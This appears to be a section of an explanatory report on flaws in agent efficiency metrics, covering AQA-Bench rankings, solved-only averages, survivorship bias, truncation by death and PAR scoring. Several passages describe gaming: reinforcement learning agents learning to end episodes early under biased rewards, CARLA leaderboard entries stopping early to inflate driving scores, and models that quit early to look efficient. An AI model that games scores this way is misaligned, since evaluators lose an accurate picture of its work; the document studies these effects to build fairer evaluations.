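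Agents can also end a run themselves. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients and limits each run to 150 actions. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent called "finish" with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no operation, so the agent had usually started the work. Gemini 3.7 Flash used the fewest steps, 46.2 on average, and all 87 of its incomplete runs ended before the limit. Its low step count therefore reflects both fast work and unfinished work.

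Failed runs aren't always short, however. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives agents 90 minutes for each of 46 command-line tasks. In 518 of 660 unresolved runs (79%), the agent was still working when time ran out, and it stopped on its own in only 19%. When most failures use the whole budget, a total of steps or minutes correctly makes them look less efficient.

Both patterns occur in AQA-Bench. In the depth-first task, Vicuna-13B left 66% of the nodes unvisited and DeepSeek-MoE-16B left 63%, so they got about equally far. Vicuna-13B's cumulative gap was 13.23, roughly the total for 20 steps at a gap of 0.66. DeepSeek-MoE-16B's was 4.78, which fits runs of six or seven steps. DeepSeek-MoE-16B looks almost three times as efficient, mainly because it failed sooner.

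### What the evaluator charges for missing steps

Suppose an agent stops after step k of an episode that could have lasted n steps, and the evaluator charges it c for stopping. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gaps at each step, the agent's total is g₁ + … + g_k + c. Playing on would have added the later gaps instead of c. Stopping therefore lowers the total whenever

c < g_(k+1) + … + g_n

Agent B shows how much depends on c. It made one valid guess out of a possible six, so five steps are missing:

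| Charge for B's missing steps | B's total | Against A (5/16) | Against C (45/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/16 | B looks better | B looks better |
| 1 for the whole exit | 17/16 | A looks better | B looks better |
| 1 for each missing step | 81/16 | A looks better | C looks better |

AQA-Bench appears to apply a single penalty of 1 for stopping early in its guessing games. This is twice the summed error of a perfect binary search, so a model that exits at once can beat a mediocre player but not a good one. In GuessNum, DeepSeek-MoE-16B has an Err_sum of 1.00 and the worst possible Err_min, also 1.00. It still ranks fifth of 13 models by Err_sum, ahead of Llama2-13B-chat, whose best guesses missed by only 1% of the range but whose errors added up to 3.24.

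Stopping early gives no advantage if every episode has the same length, or if the evaluator adds a penalty for the missing steps that is at least as large as what the agent would have added by continuing. That amount is not known exactly, but no valid step adds more than 1, so a penalty of 1 per missing step is always enough. A solved task needs no penalty because its remaining gap is 0. Agent A would still have 5/16 if its game officially lasted six steps.

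Researchers who train agents face a similar choice. The documentation for imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations, warns that environments with variable episode lengths are "considered harmful". It adds that people use them partly because ending an episode once its outcome is clear speeds up training.

Even when episodes have equal length, the cumulative gap doesn't measure success. If B repeated its guess of 10 until the sixth step, its total would be 6/16. Agent E, which guessed 1 first and found the number on its fourth guess, has a total of 14/16. B would still look more efficient than E, but because of its lucky first guess rather than because it stopped early.

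### Inverted rankings in AQA-Bench

The benchmark's story versions contain the clearest reversals. Lower is better in both columns:

| Task | Model | Goal metric | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaveBFS | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.89 | 2.81 |
| CaveBFS | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.12 | 8.07 |
| CaveDFS | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.71 | 2.99 |
| CaveDFS | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.23 | 3.62 |
| Coin | Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and DeepSeek-MoE-16B (each) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
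| Coin | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In both cave tasks, DeepSeek-MoE-16B has the worst goal score of all 13 models and the best cumulative gap. In CaveBFS it left 89% of the caves unvisited, and its cumulative gap of 2.81 is consistent with runs of about three steps. Llama2-7B-chat had the second-best gap, 5.66, and left 76% unvisited. Both gaps are smaller than 6.07, the lowest that a perfect complete run could achieve.

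In Coin, three models tie with GPT-3.5-Turbo even though they apparently never played. GPT-3.5-Turbo's best guesses were so close that its Err_min rounds to 0.00. The other three average 1.00, which suggests that almost every episode ended without a valid guess, because a valid guess always has an error below 1 and even a model that always guessed one end of the range would average only about 0.5.

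The reversals are larger on longer tasks. In the hard version of CaveBFS, GPT-4-Turbo's total rises to 14.67 because there are more caves to visit. DeepSeek-MoE-16B's total falls slightly, to 2.65, although it left 94% of the caves unvisited. A model that exits early accumulates about the same total however long the task is. In the hard version of Coin, Gemini-Pro has an Err_min of 0.00 and an Err_sum of 1.08, so two of the models with 1.00 on both metrics now score better than it on efficiency.

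The same distortion can hide an improvement. When Yang and colleagues gave models seven complete examples from other test cases, several models got much closer to the goal while their cumulative gap grew:

| Model and task | Goal metric | Cumulative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, depth-first | 0.49 → 0.14 | 2.72 → 5.74 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B, CaveDFS | 0.71 → 0.13 | 2.99 → 6.71 |
| Vicuna-13B, Coin | 1.00 → 0.13 | 1.00 → 5.48 |

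With the examples, Vicuna-13B's cumulative gap (Err_sum) became more than five times worse, probably because the model had started to give valid guesses. That metric alone would suggest that the examples did harm. In the breadth-first task, the examples cut DeepSeek-MoE-16B's cumulative gap from 8.18 to 2.60 but barely changed the share of nodes it left unvisited, which went from 0.88 to 0.86. The model seems to have covered the same small part of the graph and stopped after about three steps instead of nine.

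Yang and colleagues noticed the problem, so they usually give the goal metric priority when they compare models. They write that early termination leads to a "lower" goal metric score but sometimes a "higher" policy metric score. "Lower" has to mean worse here, and "higher" has to mean better. Err_min, G_min and the cumulative gaps are all errors, so a literal reading would imply that weak models do better on the goal and worse on efficiency, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. The literal reading works only for adherence, where a higher number is better.

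### Ratios can also rise

Dividing by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem. Suppose agent G guesses 8, the correct opening for binary search, and then writes a sentence that ends the run. If only valid guesses count as steps, G has an adherence of 1/1, the same as agent A. If the invalid reply counts too, G has 1/2. If counting stops at the first deviation, an agent that guesses 8, 12, 9, 10 and 11 has an adherence of only 2/5, so it ranks below G under both counts even though it finds the number.

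That way of counting systematically favors short runs, because a single deviation makes every later step worthless and a short run has few later steps. An agent that follows the algorithm with a probability of 0.9 at each step, whatever happened before, has an expected adherence of 0.90 in a run of one step, 0.81 in a run of three and 0.50 in a run of fourteen, even though it is equally good in all three.

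If the evaluator instead counts every step that matches the algorithm, the expected score is 0.90 at any length. Stopping early then raises the expected score only if the later steps would have been harder. That is plausible in the graph tasks, where a model has more to remember as the run goes on.

Mistral-7B's results in the depth-first task show how misleading a good ratio can be:

| Mode and model | Nodes unvisited | Cumulative gap | Adherence |
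|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 2.72 | 0.61 |
| Easy, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.35 | 5.21 | 0.61 |
| Hard, Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 4.11 | 0.61 |
| Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 8.76 | 0.51 |

In both modes, Mistral-7B has the lowest cumulative gap of all the models, and only GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini-Pro have higher adherence. Yet it left about half of the graph unvisited in easy mode and about two thirds in hard mode. Its runs in easy mode seem to have lasted about five steps, whereas a complete depth-first walk takes 7 to 13. The budget was 20 steps, so most of these runs probably ended with an invalid reply.

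A model would produce scores like these if it followed the algorithm correctly down one branch, where the next move is obvious, and its run ended in failure at the first dead end, where it has to backtrack using its earlier moves. The published averages can't confirm this explanation, but they show that two policy metrics can agree and both be misleading, because stopping early improves both.

### Agents that learn to end the episode

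Nobody trained the models in AQA-Bench on its scores, so their early exits are accidental. A reinforcement learning agent, however, learns from its total reward, so a penalty for every step can teach it to end the episode early.

*Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) illustrates this with a robot on a grid of three rows and four columns. One exit gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1, and the robot sometimes slips sideways when it moves. If each step carries a penalty of 0.04, the best policy takes a long, safe route to the good exit. If the penalty is more than 1.6284 per step, the robot should generally head for the nearest exit, even the bad one. For example, from the corner above the bad exit, the route to the good exit passes through three more squares. These add a penalty of almost 4.9 or more, which outweighs the good exit's extra reward of 2.

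In Gao's example, the designer chooses the penalty for each step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which the penalty comes from the learning method itself. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier is trained to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward when its actions resemble the expert's. One common reward is log D, where D is the classifier's estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert. Because D is below 1, this reward is always negative, so the agent receives a penalty at every step even when it imitates the expert well.

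In the standard mathematics, an agent enters an absorbing state when an episode ends and can never leave it. Many algorithms give this state a reward of zero, often implicitly. If the rewards for continuing are negative, the agent can gain by ending the episode quickly, even if the expert never would. Giving zero reward after the end is equivalent to adding no penalty for missing steps.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and each future reward counts 1% less for every step of delay, a common setting. An agent that plays on forever gets a total of −100, while one that ends the episode after three steps gets −2.97. If the absorbing state also gave −1 per step, both would get −100, and ending the episode would gain nothing.

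Rewards can also be biased toward continuing. Another common reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so an agent can accumulate reward by circling near places the expert visited without finishing the task. Kostrikov and colleagues tried this reward with a classifier that had learned nothing and always returned 0.5. On a task that rewards a simulated one-legged robot for staying upright, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

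A reward that can be positive or negative doesn't fully avoid the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative. The agent then often learns to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. The classifier's training data then shows whether the expert's episodes end, so the reward for ending an episode can reflect whether the expert would end it. On the robot arm tasks, their agent quickly learned to imitate human demonstrations.

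The remedy has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), which calls the tendency to end episodes early "termination bias", points out that only some endings may complete the task. If most of the reward comes from reaching the end, the agent may fail to distinguish success from other ways of stopping. In GuessNum, too, both a correct guess and an invalid reply end the run.

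An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early can also look good if it is tested only on tasks where stopping early is the right choice. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two versions of an environment in which the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the episode. Every reward is −1 in one version and +1 in the other. The biased algorithm does well in the version with negative rewards and badly in the other. Testing on both shows whether an algorithm has learned the task or just tends to stop.

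For a language model trained to minimise the cumulative gap in AQA-Bench, the best strategy would depend on the task. In the guessing game, exiting immediately seems to give a cumulative gap of 1, so a model capable of binary search would do better by playing. In the breadth-first task, a complete run gives a cumulative gap of at least 6.07, so an immediate invalid reply would be the better choice if its gap were smaller than that.

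### Shorter runs have fewer violations

Counts of broken rules have the same weakness, because an agent that has stopped can't break any more. Participants in the public leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA exploited this deliberately. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defined the driving score as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each infraction. Driving further therefore increased the percentage completed but risked an infraction that would also reduce the score for the distance already covered.

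Suppose infractions reduce the score by an average factor of I per kilometre. A car that stops after d kilometres of a route of length L then scores about

100 × (d / L) × I^d

This is highest at d = −1 / ln(I), unless the route ends first. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, estimated I at 0.43 for their own driving system, which gives a best stopping distance of 1.18 kilometres on routes of about 10 kilometres. They made the car stop after 1.5 kilometres, because the estimate was rough:

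| | Route completed | Infraction score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

Higher is better in every column. The driving score rose more than fivefold, although the car drove no better and covered about a sixth of the distance. The leading entries on the public leaderboard completed at most 18.1% of their routes, which Zimmerlin and colleagues take as a sign that all of them stopped early in some way. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 to remove the incentive to stop early.

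Breaking a rule can end a run early. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a simulated science laboratory, where examining objects in the wrong order could end an episode after one or two steps. Agents without safeguards took 220 actions in 20 episodes, while agents whose software blocked the forbidden actions took 625, which gave them more chances to break rules. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the share of episodes with at least one violation instead of violations per action.

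Early termination can also distort comparisons between environments. In *CAPSULE* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, violations rose sharply for a simulated robot whose episodes continued after it fell over. For a walking robot in the same study, unsafe behaviour often ended the episode, which limited how many violations it could commit.

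## Efficiency measured only on solved tasks

An agent that fails after a few steps can look efficient. A common remedy is to average steps, or another policy metric, over only the tasks the agent solved. In the small guessing game, this solved-only efficiency removes agent B's advantage. B never found the number, so it has no score, while A and E each have four steps.

Xue and colleagues measure web agents' efficiency only on solved tasks. They divide the agent's steps on each task by the length of a reference solution, then average the ratios. Including failures would have made the agents look less efficient. For three of the agents, failed tasks took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because the agents repeated actions or met unexpected pop-ups.

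The trouble is that the average now covers different tasks for different agents.

### Solving harder tasks raises the average

Suppose agent P solves only 20 easy tasks. Agent Q solves the same 20 and 60 harder ones:

| Agent | Steps on each of 20 easy tasks | Steps on each of 60 harder tasks | Average over solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | fails | 5 |
| Q | 4 | 15 | 12.25 |

Q takes fewer steps on every task that both agents solve, but its average step count is more than twice as high. If Q gave up on all the harder tasks, its average would fall to 4. Any solved task that takes more steps than the agent's current average makes the agent look less efficient.

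Measuring efficiency only on solved tasks introduces a selection effect, because an agent's successes determine which tasks count. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025), a paper on agents that use software tools, calls this survivorship bias and therefore also reports the efficiency of failed runs. Human baselines have the same bias if they include only people who finished the task.

Dividing the step count by a reference length, as Xue and colleagues do, corrects for some of this. If the easy tasks need 4 steps and the harder ones 12, P's average ratio is 1.25 and Q's is 1.19, and Q correctly comes out ahead. But if the harder tasks need only 10 steps, Q's ratio rises to 1.38 and P looks better again. The ratio adjusts for longer tasks, but agents may also waste a larger share of their steps on difficult ones. In Xue and colleagues' tests, the web agent Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as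 the human reference, while other agents took about as many as the human. Operator explored websites extensively to complete more tasks, while the others tended to commit to one approach and get stuck. Some of Operator's extra steps may therefore come from tasks that the others failed.

A step budget can also make a poor method look good. Suppose an evaluator runs agents A and C on all 16 possible targets with a budget of five guesses. C guesses upwards from 1, so it finds only the numbers 1 to 5, in an average of 3 guesses. A uses binary search and finds all 16, in an average of 3.38. C looks more efficient because its average leaves out the 11 games it failed to solve within the budget.

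### The effect in published results

*M-Plan* compares its planning system with an earlier one, HiPlan, on a set of planning puzzles. Both use the language model Qwen3-32B:

| System | Success rate | Steps per solved task | Steps per task, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPlan | 22.2% | 13.48 | 26.33 |
| M-Plan | 52.8% | 15.42 | 22.30 |

HiPlan looks faster when the average covers only solved tasks, but slower when it covers all tasks. *M-Plan* warns that a low success rate can reduce the solved-only average, because the agent may succeed only on easier tasks, so it also reports this average divided by the success rate. The table implies that failed runs averaged 30 steps for both systems, so almost all of them probably hit a limit. Including failures in the average is reasonable here because they were long. It would be misleading in WebShop, where most failures come from buying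 the wrong product within the first few steps, and *M-Plan* omits the all-task average there.

Grouping tasks by difficulty can reveal the effect within a single set of results. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) groups tasks by the length of a reference solution. Adding AMM to the agent slightly reduced the average number of steps on solved tasks, from 24.48 to 24.03. Yet the average rose from 20.75 to 44.13 on medium tasks and from 37.37 to 39.96 on long ones. The overall average fell because the agent solved more short tasks (46.6% instead of 33.0%) and solved them in slightly fewer steps.

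*APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phone apps, found that more accurate models generally used fewer actions. Accuracy was more weakly linked to its measure of wasted actions, because agents specialised in operating screens solved far fewer tasks but had short runs on the ones they solved.

### Separate measures for right and wrong answers

*DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still measures efficiency only on solved tasks, but adds separate measures for failures. Agents answer 492 financial questions by searching about 2.06 million records, with little guidance on where to look. For correct answers, execution efficiency is the number of steps in a reference solution divided by the number the agent took.

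For wrong answers, they measure progress through milestones, the intermediate results that a solution needs. The goal progress rate is the share of milestones the agent reached. Temporal progress efficiency measures how promptly it reached them. A milestone reached at step t counts

0.9^max(t − N, 0)

where N is the number of steps in the reference solution. A milestone reached within N steps counts fully, and each step of delay after that takes off a tenth of what is left. The score is the average over the milestones the agent reached.

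Four of the eight models show why the measures need to appear together:

| Model | Correct answers | Efficiency when correct | Milestones reached when wrong | Promptness when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.4% | 0.42 | 45.1% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.8% | 0.32 | 33.6% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34.1% | 0.16 | 24.7% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 0.46 | 18.5% | 0.75 |

GPT-5.4 has the lowest accuracy of all eight models and the highest efficiency. It ran with reasoning switched off, its default setting, whereas the other models reasoned before answering, so the table doesn't show the best it could do. On questions it got wrong, it averaged 11.8 model requests, compared with 41.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

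GPT-5.4's high promptness score comes from a second selection effect, since the score counts only milestones the agent reached. Suppose a reference solution has three steps and five milestones. An agent that reaches one milestone at step 2 and then stops scores a perfect 1. An agent that reaches the same milestone at step 2 and three more at steps 5, 8 and 10 scores 0.72, although it made four times as much progress. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 and two other models as disengaged, because these models stop early and so reach their few milestones early.

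Difficulty may also distort the efficiency scores. The models' average accuracy fell from 37.7% on medium questions to 17.5% on hard ones, but their average efficiency rose from 0.29 to 0.33. Perhaps the models solved hard questions only when they went almost straight to the answer. Another possible reason is that hard questions tend to have longer reference solutions, while an agent can make several tool calls in one step.

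The progress measures also cover different questions for each model, because they include only the questions that model gets wrong. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this means they can miss an agent that reaches the right answer by accident or through flawed reasoning.

### Comparing agents on tasks both solved

The evaluator can instead compare two agents only on the tasks that both solved. In MTR-Bench, Li and colleagues define the efficiency of agent X over agent Y as

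Eff(X, Y) = shared tasks on which X took fewer turns / all shared tasks

Ties count for neither agent, so if X is faster on four of ten shared tasks and Y on three, Eff(X, Y) is 0.4 and Eff(Y, X) is 0.3. Q's efficiency over P is 1, which is right for those two agents.

Li and colleagues applied this measure to three reasoning models, using 100 problems from each of four task categories that all three had solved. The most accurate model, o3-mini, was the least efficient, often needing more turns than QwQ-32B and R1. R1 was the most efficient. They also report the average number of turns each model took on the problems it solved:

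| Model | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard | Turns per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 56.1% | 41.8% | 31.2% | 8.97 |
| R1 | 48.6% | 37.3% | 29.2% | 6.94 |
| QwQ-32B | 49.6% | 33.7% | 25.6% | 5.87 |

QwQ-32B ranks ahead of R1 by average number of turns, but R1 ranks first when models are compared on shared problems. Much of the difference comes from tasks with hidden rules, such as a maze in which the left and right controls may be swapped. On the hard versions, R1 solved 32.8% in an average of 7.13 turns, and QwQ-32B solved 25.3% in an average of 3.49. R1's average may be higher because it solved problems that QwQ-32B did not. The two measures could also disagree on identical problems, because the comparison counts how often a model is faster, while the average depends on how much faster it is.

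Comparing models only on tasks they all solved leaves out the problems that only the stronger model solved. When Li and colleagues allowed only five turns, o3-mini had no clear advantage in accuracy, but its accuracy improved the most as the limit rose. Its extra turns may be useful on harder problems even if they are wasteful on those that all three models can solve.

Comparing agents only on tasks that both solve can also favour a poor method. With a budget of five guesses, A and C both find the numbers 1 to 5. C is faster on 1, 2 and 3, and A is faster on 4 and 5, so C wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The comparison is fair in that both agents face the same targets, but it excludes all the targets on which C does badly, because C fails to find them.

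### Comparisons that go in a circle

Pairwise results may not produce a ranking at all. In this example, three agents each solve two of three tasks:

| Agent | Steps on task 1 | Steps on task 2 | Steps on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | fails | 6 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | fails |
| Z | fails | 6 | 4 |

Task 1 is the only task that both X and Y solve, and X is faster on it. Y and Z both solve only task 2, where Y is faster, and Z and X both solve only task 3, where Z is faster. X therefore beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a perfect score of 1. A tie would make more sense, because all three have the same success rate and average 5 steps on the tasks they solve.

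Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using only tasks that all three models solved, but no task in the example meets that condition. The set of tasks solved by every agent can only shrink as an evaluator adds agents, and one weak agent can reduce it to a few easy tasks.

A common set can still produce a cycle, because the measure counts the tasks on which one agent is faster than another. Suppose all three agents solve all three tasks, X in 4, 5 and 6 steps, Y in 5, 6 and 4, and Z in 6, 4 and 5. X is faster than Y on two tasks, Y is faster than Z on two, and Z is faster than X on two. Comparing average steps on the common set would avoid this cycle, and here it would again give a tie, since each agent averages 5 steps.

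### Truncation by death

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when patients die before researchers can measure the outcome of a trial. In *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, Rubin (2006) describes a trial of a drug for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The outcome was quality of life after two years, measured by lung capacity, but many patients did not live that long.

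Their quality of life is undefined, which is different from a value that exists but was not recorded. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) calls the first case truncation by death and the second censoring. Failed agent runs can be of either kind. Agent C's run in the original game resembles censoring, because C would have finished with a larger budget. A run stuck in an endless loop resembles truncation by death, because the agent would never succeed under any budget and its number of steps to success is therefore undefined.

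Comparing only the survivors can give the wrong answer, as Rubin shows with an invented population. Higher scores mean a better quality of life:

| Group | Share of patients | Average score if treated | Average score if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Would live only if treated | 40% | 600 | dies |
| Would live only if untreated | 20% | dies | 800 |
| Would die either way | 20% | dies | dies |

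The drug raises survival from 40% to 60% and improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would live either way. But treated survivors average 700 points and untreated survivors 750, because the treated survivors include many frail patients whom the drug kept alive. Comparing only survivors therefore makes the drug seem to reduce quality of life. Similarly, Q's average includes harder tasks that P failed.

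Rubin's solution is principal stratification, a method he developed with Constantine Frangakis in 2002. It groups patients by whether they would survive under each treatment. The treatment a patient receives doesn't change their group, so comparing outcomes within a group gives a causal effect. Only patients who would survive under either treatment have a defined quality of life under both. The average difference in their quality of life between the two treatments is the survivor average causal effect, which is 200 in Rubin's example.

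Scoring patients who die as 0 would make it possible to compare all patients, but Rubin objects that this mixes facts with a value judgement about how death compares with a poor quality of life. If the four groups in his example were the same size, this scoring would make the drug's average effect on quality of life zero.

It is hard to identify the patients who would live under either treatment. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* discusses SCORAD, a trial that compared one dose of radiotherapy with several. Each patient received only one of the two schedules, so nobody could observe whether that patient would have survived the other. Researchers therefore need assumptions or additional information, such as patients' health before treatment. Without either, the data in Rubin's example show only that the effect lies between −200 and 200.

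*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises a broader objection. The group that would survive either way is unknown and may be small or empty, so an effect within it may be of little use for decisions. Estimating the effect also depends on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove.

### Running both agents on the same task

An evaluator can usually reset a task and give it to a second agent, which is impossible with a patient. The evaluator then sees whether both agents, only one or neither solved each task. Rubin (2006), replying to commenters, agreed that researchers can avoid assumptions about how outcomes are distributed if they observe the groups directly. For P and Q, the evaluator can find the 20 tasks that both solved without a statistical model.

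An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. If two agents each have an independent 50% chance of solving a task, both will solve it in only a quarter of paired runs. With one run per agent, luck therefore partly determines which tasks both agents solve. Repeated runs give a success rate for each task, but efficiency on that task is still measured only on the successful runs.

Suppose two agents each solve a task in 5 steps in a third of their runs and take a wrong turn in the rest. After a wrong turn, one agent always fails, while the other recovers and finishes in 15 steps. The first agent averages 5 steps over its solved runs and the second averages 11.67, although the second does equally well without a wrong turn and also solves the task after one. Limiting the comparison to pairs of successful runs doesn't fix this, because it still excludes the first agent's failures.

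The set of tasks that both agents solve also depends on the step budget. *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) points out that the group of patients who would survive under either treatment can change during a study, so results at different times may describe different people. In the guessing game, with a budget of five guesses, A and C both find five of the numbers, and C is faster on three of them. With a budget of 16, both agents find all 16 numbers, and A is faster on 13.

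## Scores that charge for failed episodes

Leaving failed episodes out of an average changes which tasks count, so many evaluators keep every episode and penalize the failures instead. They may add extra steps to a failed episode, apply a fixed penalty or give it a score of 0. The size of the penalty determines whether a quick failure can still score better than a slow success.

### Filling in the missing steps

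Carry-forward scoring assumes that an agent whose run ended early would have stayed where it was. The evaluator repeats the last recorded gap for every step left in the budget. If a run stops after step k of a budget of n steps, with gaps g₁ to g_k, its total is

g₁ + … + g_k + (n − k) × g_k

A solved task ends with a gap of 0, so it adds nothing more to the total. In the small guessing game, agent B guessed 10, one away from the target, and then broke the format. With a budget of six steps, its gap of 1/16 counts six times, for a total of 6/16. Agent A found the number with a total of 5/16, so it now ranks first.

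But with a budget of four steps, B totals 4/16 and beats A again, although A still finds the number in time. Even with six steps, B ranks ahead of agent E, which also finds the number but totals 14/16 because of a poor first guess. Each step added to the budget adds 1/16 to B's total without changing E's, so B falls behind E only when the budget reaches 15 steps.

Carry-forward scoring works better in the graph tasks of AQA-Bench than in the guessing game. Coverage never falls in the graph tasks, so continuing can't add more error than the evaluator adds when an agent stops early. In the guessing game, the next guess can be further from the target than the last. Agent D guessed 12 and then 2 through 6, for a total error of 36/16. If it had written an invalid sentence after its first guess, carry-forward scoring would have given it only 6/16.

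The averages published by Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate for CaveBFS. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, 17 missing steps at a gap of 0.89 each add about 15 to its cumulative gap of 2.81, for a total of about 18. For GPT-4-Turbo, even 20 missing steps at 0.12 each would add only 2.4 to its 8.07. Its total is at most about 10.5, so it no longer ranks behind DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

The same estimate removes Mistral-7B's lead in the depth-first task. Adding about 15 missing steps at a gap of 0.49 each raises its total from 2.72 to about 10, while GPT-4-Turbo's total can't exceed about 4.5.

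An agent that never gives a valid answer has no gap to carry forward. The evaluator can assign it a gap of 1 for every step, which gives the worst possible total.

### Fixed penalties

Researchers who compare solvers, programs for hard logic and planning problems, face the same difficulty with time instead of steps. They stop each run at a cutoff, and a solver that has found nothing by then has no solution time. *ParamILS* (2014), which describes a method for tuning such programs automatically, counts a failed run as a constant multiple of the cutoff. The result is the penalized average runtime, or PAR:

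PAR-k = (time on solved tasks + k × cutoff × number of unsolved tasks) / number of tasks

PAR10 is the common version with k = 10. The penalty doesn't depend on how long the failed run lasted, so a solver that crashes after one second receives the same penalty as one that runs until the cutoff.

*Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) reports three penalty factors side by side for two methods, TOT and TCT, on 240 tasks with a cutoff of 300 seconds. The times per solved task follow from the published scores:

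| Method | Solved | Seconds per solved task | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 19.6 | 196 | 385 | 1,895 |
| TCT | 175 | 20.8 | 96 | 178 | 828 |

TOT is slightly faster on the tasks it solves, but TCT scores much better under all three penalties because it solves almost twice as many tasks. Under PAR-10, penalties make up 98% of TCT's score and more than 99% of TOT's. With a factor that large, the score depends almost entirely on the number of failures.

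The choice of factor can also decide the ranking. Suppose the budget is 20 steps, and one agent solves 80% of its tasks in 16 steps each while another solves 70% in 5 steps each. The faster agent wins under PAR-1, with a score of 9.5 against 16.8, but the agent that solves more tasks wins under PAR-10, with 52.8 against 63.5. They tie at a factor of 4.65.

The International SAT Competition compares solvers that look for a way to make a logical formula true. In recent years it has used a penalty factor of 2 and a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, values that Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, call "essentially arbitrary". They rescored the 2023 competition with other values. The winner stayed first whatever the penalty factor when the cutoff was 5,000 seconds, but the fourth-place solver would have won with a factor of 2 and a cutoff well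 below 1,000 seconds.

Graham and colleagues also express the penalty in terms of how much an answer is worth. Under PAR, an answer's value falls steadily with time, then drops to zero at the cutoff. An answer that arrives just before the cutoff is worth half as much as an instant one if the factor is 2, and nine tenths as much if the factor is 10. An evaluator can therefore choose the factor by asking how much such a late answer is worth to the user.

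The factor doesn't affect the relative ranking of some pairs of solvers. If one solver has finished at least as many tasks as another at every time limit, it can't rank lower under any rule that rewards faster solutions. In the 2023 competition, the winner had this kind of lead over only two other solvers.

*Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) warns that PAR scores from different sets of tasks are not comparable. It studies programs that choose a solver for each task, and it rescales their PAR10 scores so that 0 matches an oracle that always picks the best solver for each task and 1 matches using the single best solver every time. Agent evaluators would need to make a similar adjustment, since PAR10 counts a failure as 200 steps if the budget is 20 steps, but as 1,000 if it is 100.

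### The cost of one success

An evaluator can also charge for what failures actually cost. The expected cost per success is the number of steps spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes:

cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the success rate, s is the average number of steps in a successful attempt, and f is the average number in a failed one. If the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, it fails (1 − p) / p times on average.

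*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses this measure for programs that search for the lowest value of a mathematical function. It counts the program's evaluations of the function and calls the result the average runtime, an estimate of the expected running time with restarts. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the money spent on running language models. Its cost-of-pass is the average cost of an attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer.

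Counting the guesses spent on failures reverses the earlier comparison on all 16 targets with a budget of five guesses, in which agent C looked more efficient than agent A. C spent 15 guesses on the five targets it found and 55 on the 11 it missed, so it used 70/5, or 14, guesses per success. A found every target, so its average stays at 3.38 guesses.

But short failures can still make a weak agent look good:

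| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 10% |
| Steps per success | 10 | 5 |
| Steps per failure | 20 | 1 |
| Cost per success | 15 | 14 |

The second agent fails nine times out of ten, but nine failures take only 9 steps in total. This result is fair if checking which attempts succeeded takes no extra work and each retry is independent of earlier ones. An agent that guesses a password meets the first condition, because the login page rejects every wrong guess.

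If someone has to check every attempt, the second agent needs ten checks per success and the first needs 1.25. If each check counts as v steps, the second agent uses 14 + 10v steps per success and the first uses 15 + 1.25v. The first agent therefore uses fewer steps per success when a check counts as more than about 0.11 steps. Checking will almost always take more than that if a person has to read a report or an engineer has to review code.

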